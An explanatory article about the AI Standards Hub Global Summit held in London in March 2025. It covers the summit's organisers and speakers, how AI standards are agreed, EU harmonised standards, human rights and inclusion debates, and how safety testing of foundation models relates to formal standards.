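# The AI Standards Hub Global Summit, London, March 2025

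## What was the summit, who organised it and who took part?

The AI Standards Hub Global Summit was an international conference on technical standards for artificial intelligence, held in London and online on 17 and 18 March 2025. The AI Standards Hub, which convened it, is a partnership of three British institutions: the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for data science and AI; the British Standards Institution (BSI); and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The Hub's official event page, *Global Summit 2025*, lists three outside partners: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with over 100 partners in 17 countries. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) supports the Hub, and one of its ministers gave the first keynote. The first day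 covered the general state of AI standards, and the second covered foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

The summit was held at the Queen Elizabeth II Centre in Westminster. On the same two days, AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's showcase of data science and AI, filled most of the building. The Institute's floor plan for visitors, *Find your way around AI UK 2025* (2025), puts the summit on the ground floor and marks it "Invitation only". Anyone could follow the sessions by livestream, as the AI Standards Hub had announced in its advance notice, *Global Summit*, and recordings of both days are online. The summit's closing panel was probably shared with the AI UK audience, because AI UK's timetable lists a session on the same subject, standardisation and the future of AI assurance, at the same time, four o'clock on the second day.

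### Standards and how people agree on them

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, methods or definitions. Its use is normally voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, an introduction for newcomers, distinguishes technical standards from professional or ethical standards in the everyday sense because the parties reach consensus on the text and a recognised body approves it. Consensus also separates a standard from official guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly publishes voluntary guidelines for companies, but NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) uses the word "standard" only for documents established by consensus.

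Standards bodies develop and publish these documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that organisations can join directly. In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI divide the work in roughly the same way. The standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes influential standards without formal authority from governments.

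BSI, the UK's member of ISO, runs "mirror committees" that follow the international ones and settle a British position. Its committee for AI is ART/1. According to BSI's *ART/1*, it mirrors both SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and JTC 21, its European counterpart. ART/1 helps to form the British position and supplies the delegates who argue for it, so a British engineer who wants to change a clause in an international AI standard would normally start there.

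The procedure differs a little from body to body, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarises it in six stages. Someone proposes a standard, and the body checks that it is needed and that there are resources to develop it. A working group of experts writes a draft. Stakeholders comment and vote, and if the vote fails, the draft goes back to the group. The responsible committee then approves a final text and the body publishes it. Reviews follow at least every five years or so, though AI standards will probably need them sooner.

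Consensus here requires less than unanimity. At ISO the main ballot lasts three months, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If a committee had 30 participating countries and 21 voted for a draft and 9 against, the draft would have its two-thirds majority but would still fail, because 30% of the votes were negative. Countries outside the committee may also vote at this stage. If ten of them had supported the draft, it would have passed, because only 9 of 40 votes, or 22.5%, would have been negative. A determined minority can therefore hold up a text, which is one reason it matters who takes part.

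AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its developer meets stated criteria, since publishing a standard does not show that anyone follows it. Certification is a third party's written confirmation that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that the certifier, tester or inspector is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a service that BSI sells as an example of how standards and assurance connect. The service tests algorithms and datasets, and uses the international standard ISO/IEC 24027 to assess bias consistently. When DSIT published the roadmap, six months after the summit, certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was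 hard to judge and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

All of this depends on measurement, since a test result means little if a second laboratory cannot reproduce it. Each country has a national measurement institute, which maintains "standards" in another sense of the word, the references against which laboratories calibrate their instruments. Before the summit, NPL's Paul Duncan argued in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that the same discipline should extend to AI. Laboratories would trace data back to a known source, check its quality and state the uncertainty of a model's outputs. Duncan was writing on behalf of institutes like his own, and he described how to trust the results of AI systems as a major open question.

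### The Hub and its pilot

The Hub came out of the UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021, according to NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot*. The Turing Institute led it and contributed research on AI and its social effects. BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are developed and its seat in the international standards bodies, and NPL contributed expertise in measurement science. The Hub has announced that the Turing Institute has since stepped back and that NPL and BSI now lead the partnership. The Hub keeps a searchable database of standards, holds events, trains newcomers and publishes research, but it does not write standards itself. It gives special attention to groups that standards committees have tended to lack, such as civil society organisations and small firms.

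A pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with about £1.3 million of seed funding from DSIT and in-kind contributions from the partners. DSIT then commissioned an independent evaluation from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, counted 346 standards in the database, 869 user accounts and 13 events with 801 live attendees. A forum for regulators had grown from 21 to 71 participants, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. The evaluators judged the pilot widely successful.

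The figures for activity are solid enough, but the evidence about what users thought is much thinner. DSIT surveyed users from 15 February to 15 March 2023 and received 29 responses, equal to 3.34% of the accounts. It also interviewed 16 participants, while the consultants sent questionnaires to the three partners and to DSIT and read the monitoring reports. Of the 25 people who answered the question, 17 (68%) agreed that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. Of the 28 who answered a question on whether the Hub's resources had met expectations, 17 (61%) were positive, which the evaluators defined as any score from 6 to 10.

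One result is unclear. The report prints two sets of answers under the same statement, that the Hub was helping to give the UK an internationally recognised voice. In one set 67% of 24 people agreed, and in the other 56% of 25 did. Someone probably copied the wrong wording into one of the two places. The executive summary gives only the higher figure.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged most of the limits. They warned that a few answers could change the percentages a great deal because the sample was so small, and that users who had lost interest were less likely to reply. Their account of how well the partners worked together relies mostly on the partners' own reports. DSIT, which had paid for the pilot, also carried out the survey and the interviews. The evaluation is good evidence that a small group of engaged users found the Hub useful, but its evidence about everyone else is weak.

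In the evaluation, the partners and DSIT agreed that the Hub had already had some international influence, but participants were less familiar with anything specific it had done. The partners suggested, among other ideas, an international network of AI standards initiatives with the Hub as convenor and secretariat, and the evaluators recommended a sharper strategy for international outreach. A global summit fits those aims well. The Hub could also build on contacts from the pilot, since NIST, the Standards Council of Canada and the OECD had all dealt with it then and all supplied speakers in 2025. However, the partners reported that a six-month horizon and uncertain funding had kept them from setting long-term goals.

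### The run-up in Geneva and Paris

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the UK's minister for the future digital economy and online safety, announced the summit at a World Trade Organization conference on AI in Geneva. The government published her speech, *UK Statement at WTO AI Conference*, on 22 November 2024. She said the summit would examine how technical standards could contribute to AI safety and global interoperability. Regulatory interoperability means that different countries' rules are compatible enough for one system to comply with several without starting afresh for each, which was a natural benefit to emphasise to trade officials. Jones presented standards and assurance as a way round technical barriers to trade in AI. She cited a forecast that the UK's assurance market would grow sixfold, to £6.5 billion, by the end of the decade, and promised binding rules "soon" for the handful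 of companies that build the most powerful systems.

The Hub's advance notice listed a broader range of themes, including how standards relate to regulation and how to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The Hub planned to invite speakers from the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, but only the first two are on the final programme.

Neither the minister's statement of aims nor the notice mentioned human rights, but the subject became prominent in Paris on 11 February 2025. There the Hub and the OECD held an official side event of the AI Action Summit, the intergovernmental meeting that France hosted that month. The AI Standards Hub's *AI Action Summit side event* describes it as a "precursor" to London. It had two forty-minute panels at the OECD's headquarters, one on the state of AI standards and their links with regulation, measurement and certification, and the other on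 inclusion and human rights. Five of the eight panellists and both moderators spoke again in London. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, Olivier Alais of the ITU and the moderator, Ana Alania, who had all been on the human rights panel, returned for the London session on the same subject.

All three of the Hub's partners in London had worked with it in Paris five weeks earlier. OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* records that the panels were part of a half-day of three side events, which the OECD and the Hub organised with the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project and SaferAI, another group working on AI governance. The Partnership on AI was an official event partner.

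### The standards bodies and measurement institutes

The programme had room for nearly every major standards body with a hand in AI, and for four national measurement institutes.

| Body | Remit | Representative | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | International standards outside electrotechnology and telecommunications | Silvio Dulinsky | Day 1, leaders of standards bodies |
| IEC | International electrotechnical standards | Philippe Metzger | Day 1, leaders of standards bodies |
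| ITU | UN agency for telecommunications | Tomas Lamanauskas; Olivier Alais | Day 1, keynote; Day 1, human rights |
| ETSI | European telecommunications standards | Jan Ellsberger | Day 1, leaders of standards bodies |
| CEN-CENELEC | European general and electrotechnical standards | Catherine Vigneron | Day 2, assurance |
| IEEE | Independent global standards body | Ravi Subramaniam; Arti Garg | Day 2, good practice for foundation models; Day 2, environmental impact |
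| BSI | UK national standards body | Susan Taylor Martin and David Cuckow; Sahar Danesh | Day 1, leaders of standards bodies; Day 1, global inclusion |
| Standards Council of Canada | Canadian national standards body | Pierre Bilodeau | Day 1, leaders of standards bodies |
| Kenya Bureau of Standards | Kenyan national standards body | Monica Atieno Okoth | Day 1, global inclusion |
| NPL | UK measurement institute | Paul Duncan; Valerie Livina; Stacie Hoffmann | Day 1, measurement; Day 2, environmental impact; Day 2, assurance |
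| NIST | US measurement institute | Jesse Dunietz | Day 1, measurement |
| PTB (Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt) | German measurement institute | Stefan Haufe | Day 1, measurement |
| KRISS (Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science) | South Korean measurement institute | In-Ho Lee | Day 1, measurement |

ISO, the IEC, the ITU and ETSI all sent their heads or deputy heads, which suggests they took a first-time event seriously. The measurement institutes sent working scientists.

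### The other speakers

The Hub's page lists 62 speakers, some of them now shown with jobs they took after the summit. These include two of the people most involved, Florian Ostmann, listed at the London School of Economics, and Ana Alania, listed at NPL. In March 2025 both were at the Turing Institute, Ostmann as director of AI governance and Alania as a research manager, according to *Driving Global AI Cooperation* (2025), an account by Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, who took part in the summit.

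Besides Baroness Jones, the government speakers included Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who headed DSIT's work on AI assurance, and officials from Australia's industry department and France's environment ministry. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director general for digital policy, gave a keynote, and Tatjana Evas came from the EU AI Office. Jerry Sheehan and Karine Perset represented the OECD, and Peggy Hicks represented the UN human rights office. The programme listed video addresses from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, and from UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos.

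Three AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, had speakers at the summit. They were Ollie Ilott, director of the UK's newly renamed AI Security Institute, Kit Kitamura of Japan's institute and Sungpil Shin of South Korea's. Naying Hu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also spoke. The American safety institute, then part of NIST, had no speaker of its own.

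Civil society groups had a substantial share of the programme. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI gave a keynote, and the panels included speakers from digital rights groups such as the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the pan-African Paradigm Initiative, and from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank Demos. The researchers included Marta Ziosi of Oxford, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Lauriane Aufrant of Inria, the French computing institute.

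Industry took part mostly through its associations. Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded body that works on the safety of the most advanced models. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, spoke for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The Linux Foundation and the Brazilian Software Association also had speakers. No AI developer appeared on the programme under its own name, even though the summit was about standards that developers are supposed to adopt.

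Eleven of the 62 speakers worked for the Hub's three partners, and only three for organisations in Africa or Latin America. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, an undersecretary in the Philippine government's technology department, and Giovanni Tapang, a dean at the University of the Philippines, also attended together, although neither is on the published agenda. Batapa-Sigue presented her country's approach to AI at the summit.

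## What was said about regulation, human rights and who writes the standards?

Much of the summit's first day concerned how voluntary standards can help companies obey laws that differ from country to country. The OECD published the text of Jerry Sheehan's keynote on the subject, the ITU published an article based on Tomas Lamanauskas's, and a news service reported a little of Roberto Viola's. The AI Standards Hub provides recordings of the other talks and the panels, with a short note on the planned subject of each, but no transcripts. Batapa-Sigue wrote that experts at the summit had stressed how heavily AI laws depend on robust standards, but her account mostly describes the speakers' work rather than what they said in London.

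### Compatible rules instead of identical ones

Only 8% of firms in OECD countries used AI in 2023, and many of those were large or in the technology sector. Sheehan (2025) cited this figure in *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* and argued that AI would spread further only if companies faced less regulatory uncertainty and fewer inconsistencies between countries. Technical standards help because they turn general legal duties into detailed requirements, so companies know what they have to do.

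The OECD's aim is regulatory interoperability, or compatibility between legal systems, because a developer in one country may train a system on data from a second and sell it in a third. Sheehan did not want every country to pass the same law. AI carries very different risks in finance, healthcare and education, and systems vary in design, training data and the skill of their users, so uniform rules would fit many of them badly. Countries also have their own histories and economic priorities, which affect AI regulation as they affect taxation.

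He added that standards make laws more compatible only if they rest on shared principles and definitions, such as what counts as an AI system or an "AI incident". Without these, he warned, standardisation could reinforce fragmentation. For example, if one country's standard counted only events that had harmed someone as incidents, while another's included near misses, a company could follow both exactly and still keep two sets of records that no regulator could compare. Once it had built software and procedures around each definition, it would also have a reason to resist changing either.

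Sheehan's best evidence that countries can agree was the OECD's definition of an AI system, which has influenced American legislation, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. As an example of current work, he also cited a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which the OECD had published a month earlier and all 44 countries in the Global Partnership on AI had approved. The OECD also keeps a catalogue of almost a thousand tools and more than 100 metrics for trustworthy AI, he said. At the Paris summit in February it had launched a framework that lets developers of advanced AI voluntarily report, in a comparable form, on their practices under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

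All three are preparation for standards rather than technical standards as ISO or NIST use the term. The incident framework gives everyone the same form to fill in, but the catalogue lets companies choose their metrics, so two companies could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Sheehan mentioned the compliance costs of fragmented rules but put no figure on them.

A panel on regulation followed, with Tatjana Evas of the EU AI Office, Jungwook Kim of the Korea Development Institute, David Leslie of the Turing Institute and Karine Perset of the OECD. It was due to discuss the role of standards in several jurisdictions' regulatory approaches. Evas is the AI Office's lead lawyer on both the European and the international AI committees, so she deals directly with how far their texts can converge.

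### How a standard gains legal effect in the EU

Viola's keynote was on the EU's approach to governing AI. Sheehan recalled Viola's point from that morning that the AI Act's success depends on standards because they define how to comply in practice. *EU AI project will 'fall apart' without standards, Viola says* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Viola, speaking in London that day, also suggested that parts of the Act could be simplified after consultation with industry. The article did not name the summit, but the date and city match.

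Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to deal with the risks that can be "reasonably mitigated or eliminated", and to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". An engineer cannot test for acceptability without knowing what to measure and how. A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one, as it did for the AI Act in 2023. Their committees draft the text and the national members vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start from the assumption that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

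Harmonised standards are voluntary in law, and a company may prove compliance in another way. Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts leading the drafting and a speaker on the summit's second day, says this route is more complex and more costly. A small company may therefore find it hard to do without the standards.

At the time of the summit, the standards were officially due by August 2025, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were to apply a year later. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC would not finish until 2026 and that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* describes a study, based on interviews with 23 AI providers, that found the timelines unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The German AI Association was one of the study's two sponsors, and companies have an interest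 in getting more time, but the delay to the standards supports the study's finding.

Smith had already told Bertuzzi (2025), in *We can't 'timebox' EU’s AI standard setting, expert warns*, that the work was slow mainly because it was complex. The drafters had to protect fundamental rights and stay aligned with international standards. He wanted them to take the time consensus required. CEN and CENELEC later cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

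### One recruitment system in three markets

Suppose a developer sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU, the UK and South Korea. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the developer has to manage risks and document the system before selling it there. The UK has no equivalent act. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, said the government proposed to regulate AI largely through existing regulators, although it was also looking at a broader bill. For hiring, that mostly means equality and data protection law.

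Baroness Jones's keynote was due to set out the UK government's AI priorities and the role of digital standards in international governance. No published text shows whether she discussed this difference.

South Korea has a single AI law that requires labelling and sets special duties for "high-impact AI", a category that probably includes hiring software. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report on the law, Kim and Omaar (2025) argue that such duties will add to companies' paperwork without making them much more accountable.

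The developer might test the software for bias by running it on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women. If it shortlisted 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the selection rates would be 30% and 24%, a ratio of 0.8. Without a shared standard, one authority might ask for that ratio, another for the gap of six percentage points, and the third for the share of well-qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. The developer would have to design three tests and write three reports. If all three jurisdictions accepted one standard, the developer could use one method and one form of documentation, and a laboratory in Seoul could check a result from London. The developer would still need fresh data in each market, because a test on British CVs reveals little about how the software handles Korean ones.

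The standard could not settle whether 0.8 is good enough. In Britain, an employer may defend a practice that disadvantages women by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and a tribunal decides whether it is. In the EU, the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and an authority may disagree. The drafters could include a threshold, but it would not bind a court. Each of the three legal systems would also still have its own rules on what employers must tell applicants, who hears complaints and who pays compensation.

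In the EU, an ISO standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. The European committee follows a principle of "international first", but according to Danish Standards' *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025), it builds on ISO and IEC work only where that work fits the Act's objectives and covers the same types of risk. If an ISO standard mainly covered risks to the company using the software, while the Act covered risks to applicants, the developer could meet the ISO standard in full and still have to do most of the work of complying with the Act.

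### Lamanauskas on unequal capacity and AI's emissions

Lamanauskas writes in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that laws change slowly, whereas technical standards can keep up with private innovation. In the EU that spring, however, the law was already in force and companies were waiting for the standards. Standards probably do move faster than laws when experts only have to agree on a technical method, but not when the experts also have to interpret a new law.

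Lamanauskas said that the ITU had published 120 AI standards and had 130 more in development. Four months later, at a Geneva meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025), he spoke of more than 400, well above the two March figures combined, so he was probably counting differently. These figures don't measure how many companies use the standards. At the same meeting, Florian Ostmann, who had led the Hub's work, said the Hub's database listed over 250 AI standards under development and urged people to think about which ones industry would adopt. Lamanauskas also announced a database of AI standards that the ITU was building with its partners.

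Much of his London talk was about inequality between countries. A few places hold most of the patents, release most of the new tools, and store and process most of the data. Gaps in skills, infrastructure and policy could leave much of the world further behind. He put the shortfall in digital infrastructure investment at $1.6 trillion. The ITU's responses were an initiative with seven development finance institutions and an online hub of more than 50 courses in AI skills. Courses are a modest response to a shortfall of that size, but they might help a country send a qualified engineer to a standards committee.

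On the environment, Lamanauskas said that current AI could help to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030, about as much as the EU emits in a year. A winning entry in an ITU competition had reduced the energy use of 5G base stations by up to 20%. But several leading technology companies were emitting around 50% more than five years before, though this figure covers whole companies and not only their AI. He concluded that the industry was heading in the wrong direction and that standards were needed to correct this.

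The heads of the standards bodies were due to discuss how they work together, keep pace with disruptive technology and protect the public interest while supporting growth. They were also due to discuss limiting AI's harm to national security and economic stability, a wide remit for organisations with no enforcement powers.

The four measurement institutes' session covered metrics, the testing of data and systems, and "pre-normative" research, which looks for a test that works before a standard is written. The recruitment case illustrates what that research involves. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about four points at the usual 95% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 in each group, the margin is about twelve points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A standard that prescribed the ratio but not the sample size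 would let a developer pass or fail by chance.

### Can standards protect human rights?

Volker Türk spoke by video about the role of human rights expertise in AI standards, and a panel on the same theme followed. The panel was due to discuss how standards, which had worked well for internet protocols and telephone networks, could deal with AI's effects on society. The speakers included Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, Olivier Alais of the ITU and three people from civil society groups. Türk has since argued that human rights provide a framework for developing AI safely (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). Hicks, Lamanauskas and Ostmann all spoke at the Geneva meeting in July 2025, and the transcript of that meeting sets out their case more fully.

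That case starts from the observation that technical choices affect what people can do. Lamanauskas told the London audience that AI standards would affect privacy, freedom of expression and access to information. In Geneva he added that standards "end up regulating how we use technology". In the recruitment example, a required bias test could protect women before any of them had to go to court, in every country where the developer used the test.

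One objection concerns who is able to take part. The UN office and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that works with technology companies on human rights, held a workshop on this in the same week of July. OHCHR and GNI's *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025) records a broad view that many standards bodies are open in principle, but that their culture, complexity and demands on staff time keep out civil society, small firms and people from poorer countries. Some participants complained that they could not see drafts or meeting records. The summary does not attribute points to speakers because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #44 Building Trust with Technical Standards and Human Rights* reports similar complaints about cost from an earlier UN forum.

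The Hub accepted much of this before the summit. In its entry in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), it acknowledged that civil society participation and the use of human rights expertise needed to improve. In the EU, where harmonised standards have legal effects, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns about transparency and inclusiveness to the European Ombudsman, and the European Commission had to explain how it ensures accountability.

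Critics also point to industry's influence. Workshop participants heard that a dominant technology company can make a standard pointless by refusing to implement it. Drafters therefore have reason to give such companies what they want, even if each has only one voice in the room. Smith told Bertuzzi that it was an "oversimplification" to accuse large technology companies of deliberately delaying the European standards. He may well be right about the delay, but companies can influence a committee without obstructing its work.

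The deepest objection is about the standards' content. GNI (2025) criticizes some existing AI standards for deferring to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. For example, if a country's law does not forbid employers to reject gay applicants, a developer of hiring software could follow such a standard there without testing for that kind of discrimination. The same standard would then protect people in one country but not in another. This is awkward for Sheehan's approach, because deferring to local law is one of the simplest ways to make a standard compatible with many legal systems.

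Karen McCabe of the IEEE, the engineers' standards body, said in Geneva that engineers struggle to turn broad principles into measurable requirements. She said that most standards also depend on consensus, which is hard to reach because people from different parts of the world interpret human rights differently, and that standards bodies cannot adjudicate or enforce rights. Even so, the IEEE has about 100 standards published or in development in a series on issues such as bias, privacy and transparency, and it runs a certification programme alongside them.

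Other organisations had started similar work. ETSI had published a statement of values that refers to human rights, and its board had a project to bring them into its standards. The ITU had surveyed the leaders of its study groups and was preparing training for its experts. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes standards for tracing where digital media come from, had gone further by having civil society members run a task force on threats and harms as part of the drafting.

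Hicks proposed a four-step procedure for standards bodies, known as human rights due diligence. A body would identify the risks a proposed standard poses to people's rights, build the findings into its drafting, track whether the changes work, and tell the public how it has dealt with the effects. At each stage it would consult the people most likely to be affected. The meeting's official recommendations included wider use of due diligence and more participation by civil society and the Global South (ITU, 2025).

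These replies deal better with the process than with the content. Due diligence could reveal that a draft leaves gay applicants unprotected, but changing it would still require consensus, including from the countries whose laws caused the gap. The replies also contain no example of a company that changed a product because of a rights provision in a standard. Standards seem most useful where a law already recognises the right and the remaining difficulty is how to check for violations, as with sex discrimination in hiring. They are much less useful for deciding whether anyone should use a system at all. A standard could make facial recognition equally accurate for everyone without settling whether the police may use it at a protest. Hicks herself said that some technology, including some surveillance technology, should stay off the market until proper safeguards exist.

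### Speakers from Africa, Latin America and Asia

Rebecca Finlay's keynote was to draw lessons from international cooperation among governments, companies and civil society. Gabriela Ramos's video address was to cover countries' readiness and capacity for AI standardisation. A panel on global inclusion then discussed why some regions have historically played little part in writing standards.

Of the 62 speakers on the Hub's list, 9 (about 15%) worked for organisations headquartered in these three regions.

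| Region | Speakers | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 | Kenya Bureau of Standards; Paradigm Initiative |
| Latin America | 1 | Brazilian Software Association |
| Asia | 6 | Four South Korean bodies, one Japanese and one Chinese |

This method ignores nationality, and it assigns UN agencies and other international organisations to Europe or North America even though they work worldwide. It also leaves out people who attended without being listed, such as Batapa-Sigue. A different method might add a few names but probably wouldn't change the overall pattern. No listed speaker worked for an organisation based in India, Southeast Asia or the Middle East, and none of the first day's keynotes or video addresses came from one. Two of the five people on the inclusion panel worked for organisations based in London.

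Governments also have strategic reasons to help other countries take part. Hanah Zoo, who spoke on that panel, and Ostmann co-wrote *ROK-UK partnership on building capacity in digital and critical technologies standards* (Lee, Zoo and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes standardisation as a central part of the global competition over technology, which Britain and South Korea both treat as a matter of national security as well as trade. Each member country has one vote at ISO, so a government that trains another country's experts may also gain that country's support in later votes.

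## How did the summit connect AI safety work with standards and assurance?

The second day covered foundation models, for which formal standards bodies were not the only source of guidance. AI safety institutes were publishing test methods, developers had written their own safety policies, and consortia were building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer looking for a way to test a new model for dangerous abilities could get several answers from these groups. The organisers hoped to bring the safety and standards communities closer together.

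Four months before the summit, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires tests of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but that no standards existed for the quality of those tests. Part of the difficulty was that "standard" could mean different things. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), most people agreed that the most capable ("frontier") AI models needed standards, but they often didn't make clear what kind they meant.

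### Four organisations with different strengths

In the first panel of the day, the IEEE, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons discussed who should develop good practice for foundation models. The four organisations work in very different ways.

| Organisation | Speed | Openness | Access to models | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Slow, because drafts need consensus | Open in principle, but costly in time | Depends on the experts who volunteer | Strong reputation, no formal mandate from governments |
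| AI Security Institute | Fast | Government staff decide what to test and publish | Tests leading models, some before release, if developers agree | Part of the UK government, but cannot order changes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fast | Limited to its members, which are AI companies | Members build the models | Members' voluntary agreement |
| MLCommons | Fast | A consortium that companies and researchers can join | Runs its benchmarks on models | Depends on how widely people use its benchmarks |

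No single organisation on the panel could offer a test that was quick to produce, technically well informed and acceptable to people outside the industry. The people who know most about the models are in the organisation with the narrowest membership, and the process most open to outsiders is the slowest.

### Ziosi's research on standards for language models

Marta Ziosi spoke just before the panel about research into how well current standards serve the governance of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Her published work on the subject appeared ten weeks later and may differ from the talk. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards with different interests, including drafters in formal bodies, members of competing consortia, and companies and officials who use standards. Interviewing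 only drafters would have biased the sample, and one interviewee remarked that to some drafters "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

The interviews concentrated on fairness in LLMs. A tester can check hiring software for bias by comparing selection rates between groups. An LLM has no single rate to compare, because it produces text and the same model may write job adverts, summarise CVs and give career advice. Many existing standards on bias were written for simpler systems like hiring software.

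Interviewees also said that few companies were adopting international AI standards. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents. The incentives are also weak, because an LLM works without meeting a fairness standard, whereas a telephone can't make calls if it doesn't meet the network's standards. OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the committees.

An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and one interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Some said efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions that the committee had almost settled.

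Roberts and Ziosi concluded that formal standards bodies should concentrate on management procedures and "trailing-edge" problems, which experts understand fairly well. They thought consortia and safety institutes should write the detailed "leading-edge" tests, and that the two groups should work together more closely. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, but the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

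ISO funded the research, although the results are unfavourable to ISO. The paper is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are, because it includes no count of how many interviewees held each view. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that a single case study cannot represent the whole field.

### Should anyone standardise tests for advanced models yet?

The main argument for closer work between the two communities is that they lack different things. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 for risk in general and ISO 14971 for medical devices. The frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if a model acquired them. The paper's 23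 authors included Florian Ostmann and Uzma Chaudhry of the AI Standards Hub, and staff from MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada, but nobody from the five companies.

AI companies rarely explained why they had set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation has a numerical limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI companies mostly describe scenarios to avoid instead of setting numerical limits. Anthropic numbers its thresholds, but it is unclear whether level 4 for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons represents as much risk as level 4 for automated AI research.

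The medical device standard also lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences between the two could affect safety. Some AI companies use results from comparable models to decide how much testing a new model needs, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether these companies examine the differences in the same way.

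Some of the companies' frameworks include useful measures that the general risk standards rarely or never cover: reporting of serious incidents, testing by outsiders, and a quick first test that triggers a deeper one if it finds warning signs. The comparison used only public documents. The memo acknowledges that companies may do more internally, but outsiders can check only what a company discloses.

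The case against early standardisation is that there may be little worth standardising yet. Standards depend on expert agreement, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), rapid technical change has left frontier AI without a stable scientific consensus. A committee might spend two years on a test that new models pass easily, and companies could keep passing it because customers or regulators asked for it. ISO has faster procedures, including one for approving a text written by an outside organisation, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. They also note that ISO tried to write standards for the internet and largely lost out to the newer, quicker Internet Engineering Task Force.

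These arguments apply mainly to the content of tests. Long before anyone agrees on the best test, a standard could require every tester to state the model version, the prompts, the tools the model could use and the scoring rule. Two laboratories with different results could then at least find out why. This fits Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour. But if a formal standard leaves the choice of benchmark to a consortium, as they propose, civil society would have even less say in some of the most important decisions.

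### The safety institutes of South Korea and Japan, and other speakers

Sungpil Shin of the Korea AI Safety Institute and Jacob Pratt of the Partnership on AI shared a twenty-minute slot to present their organisations' recent work on foundation model safety. Shin had worked on international AI standards for more than ten years at ETRI, a South Korean research institute, so he had experience in both standards and safety.

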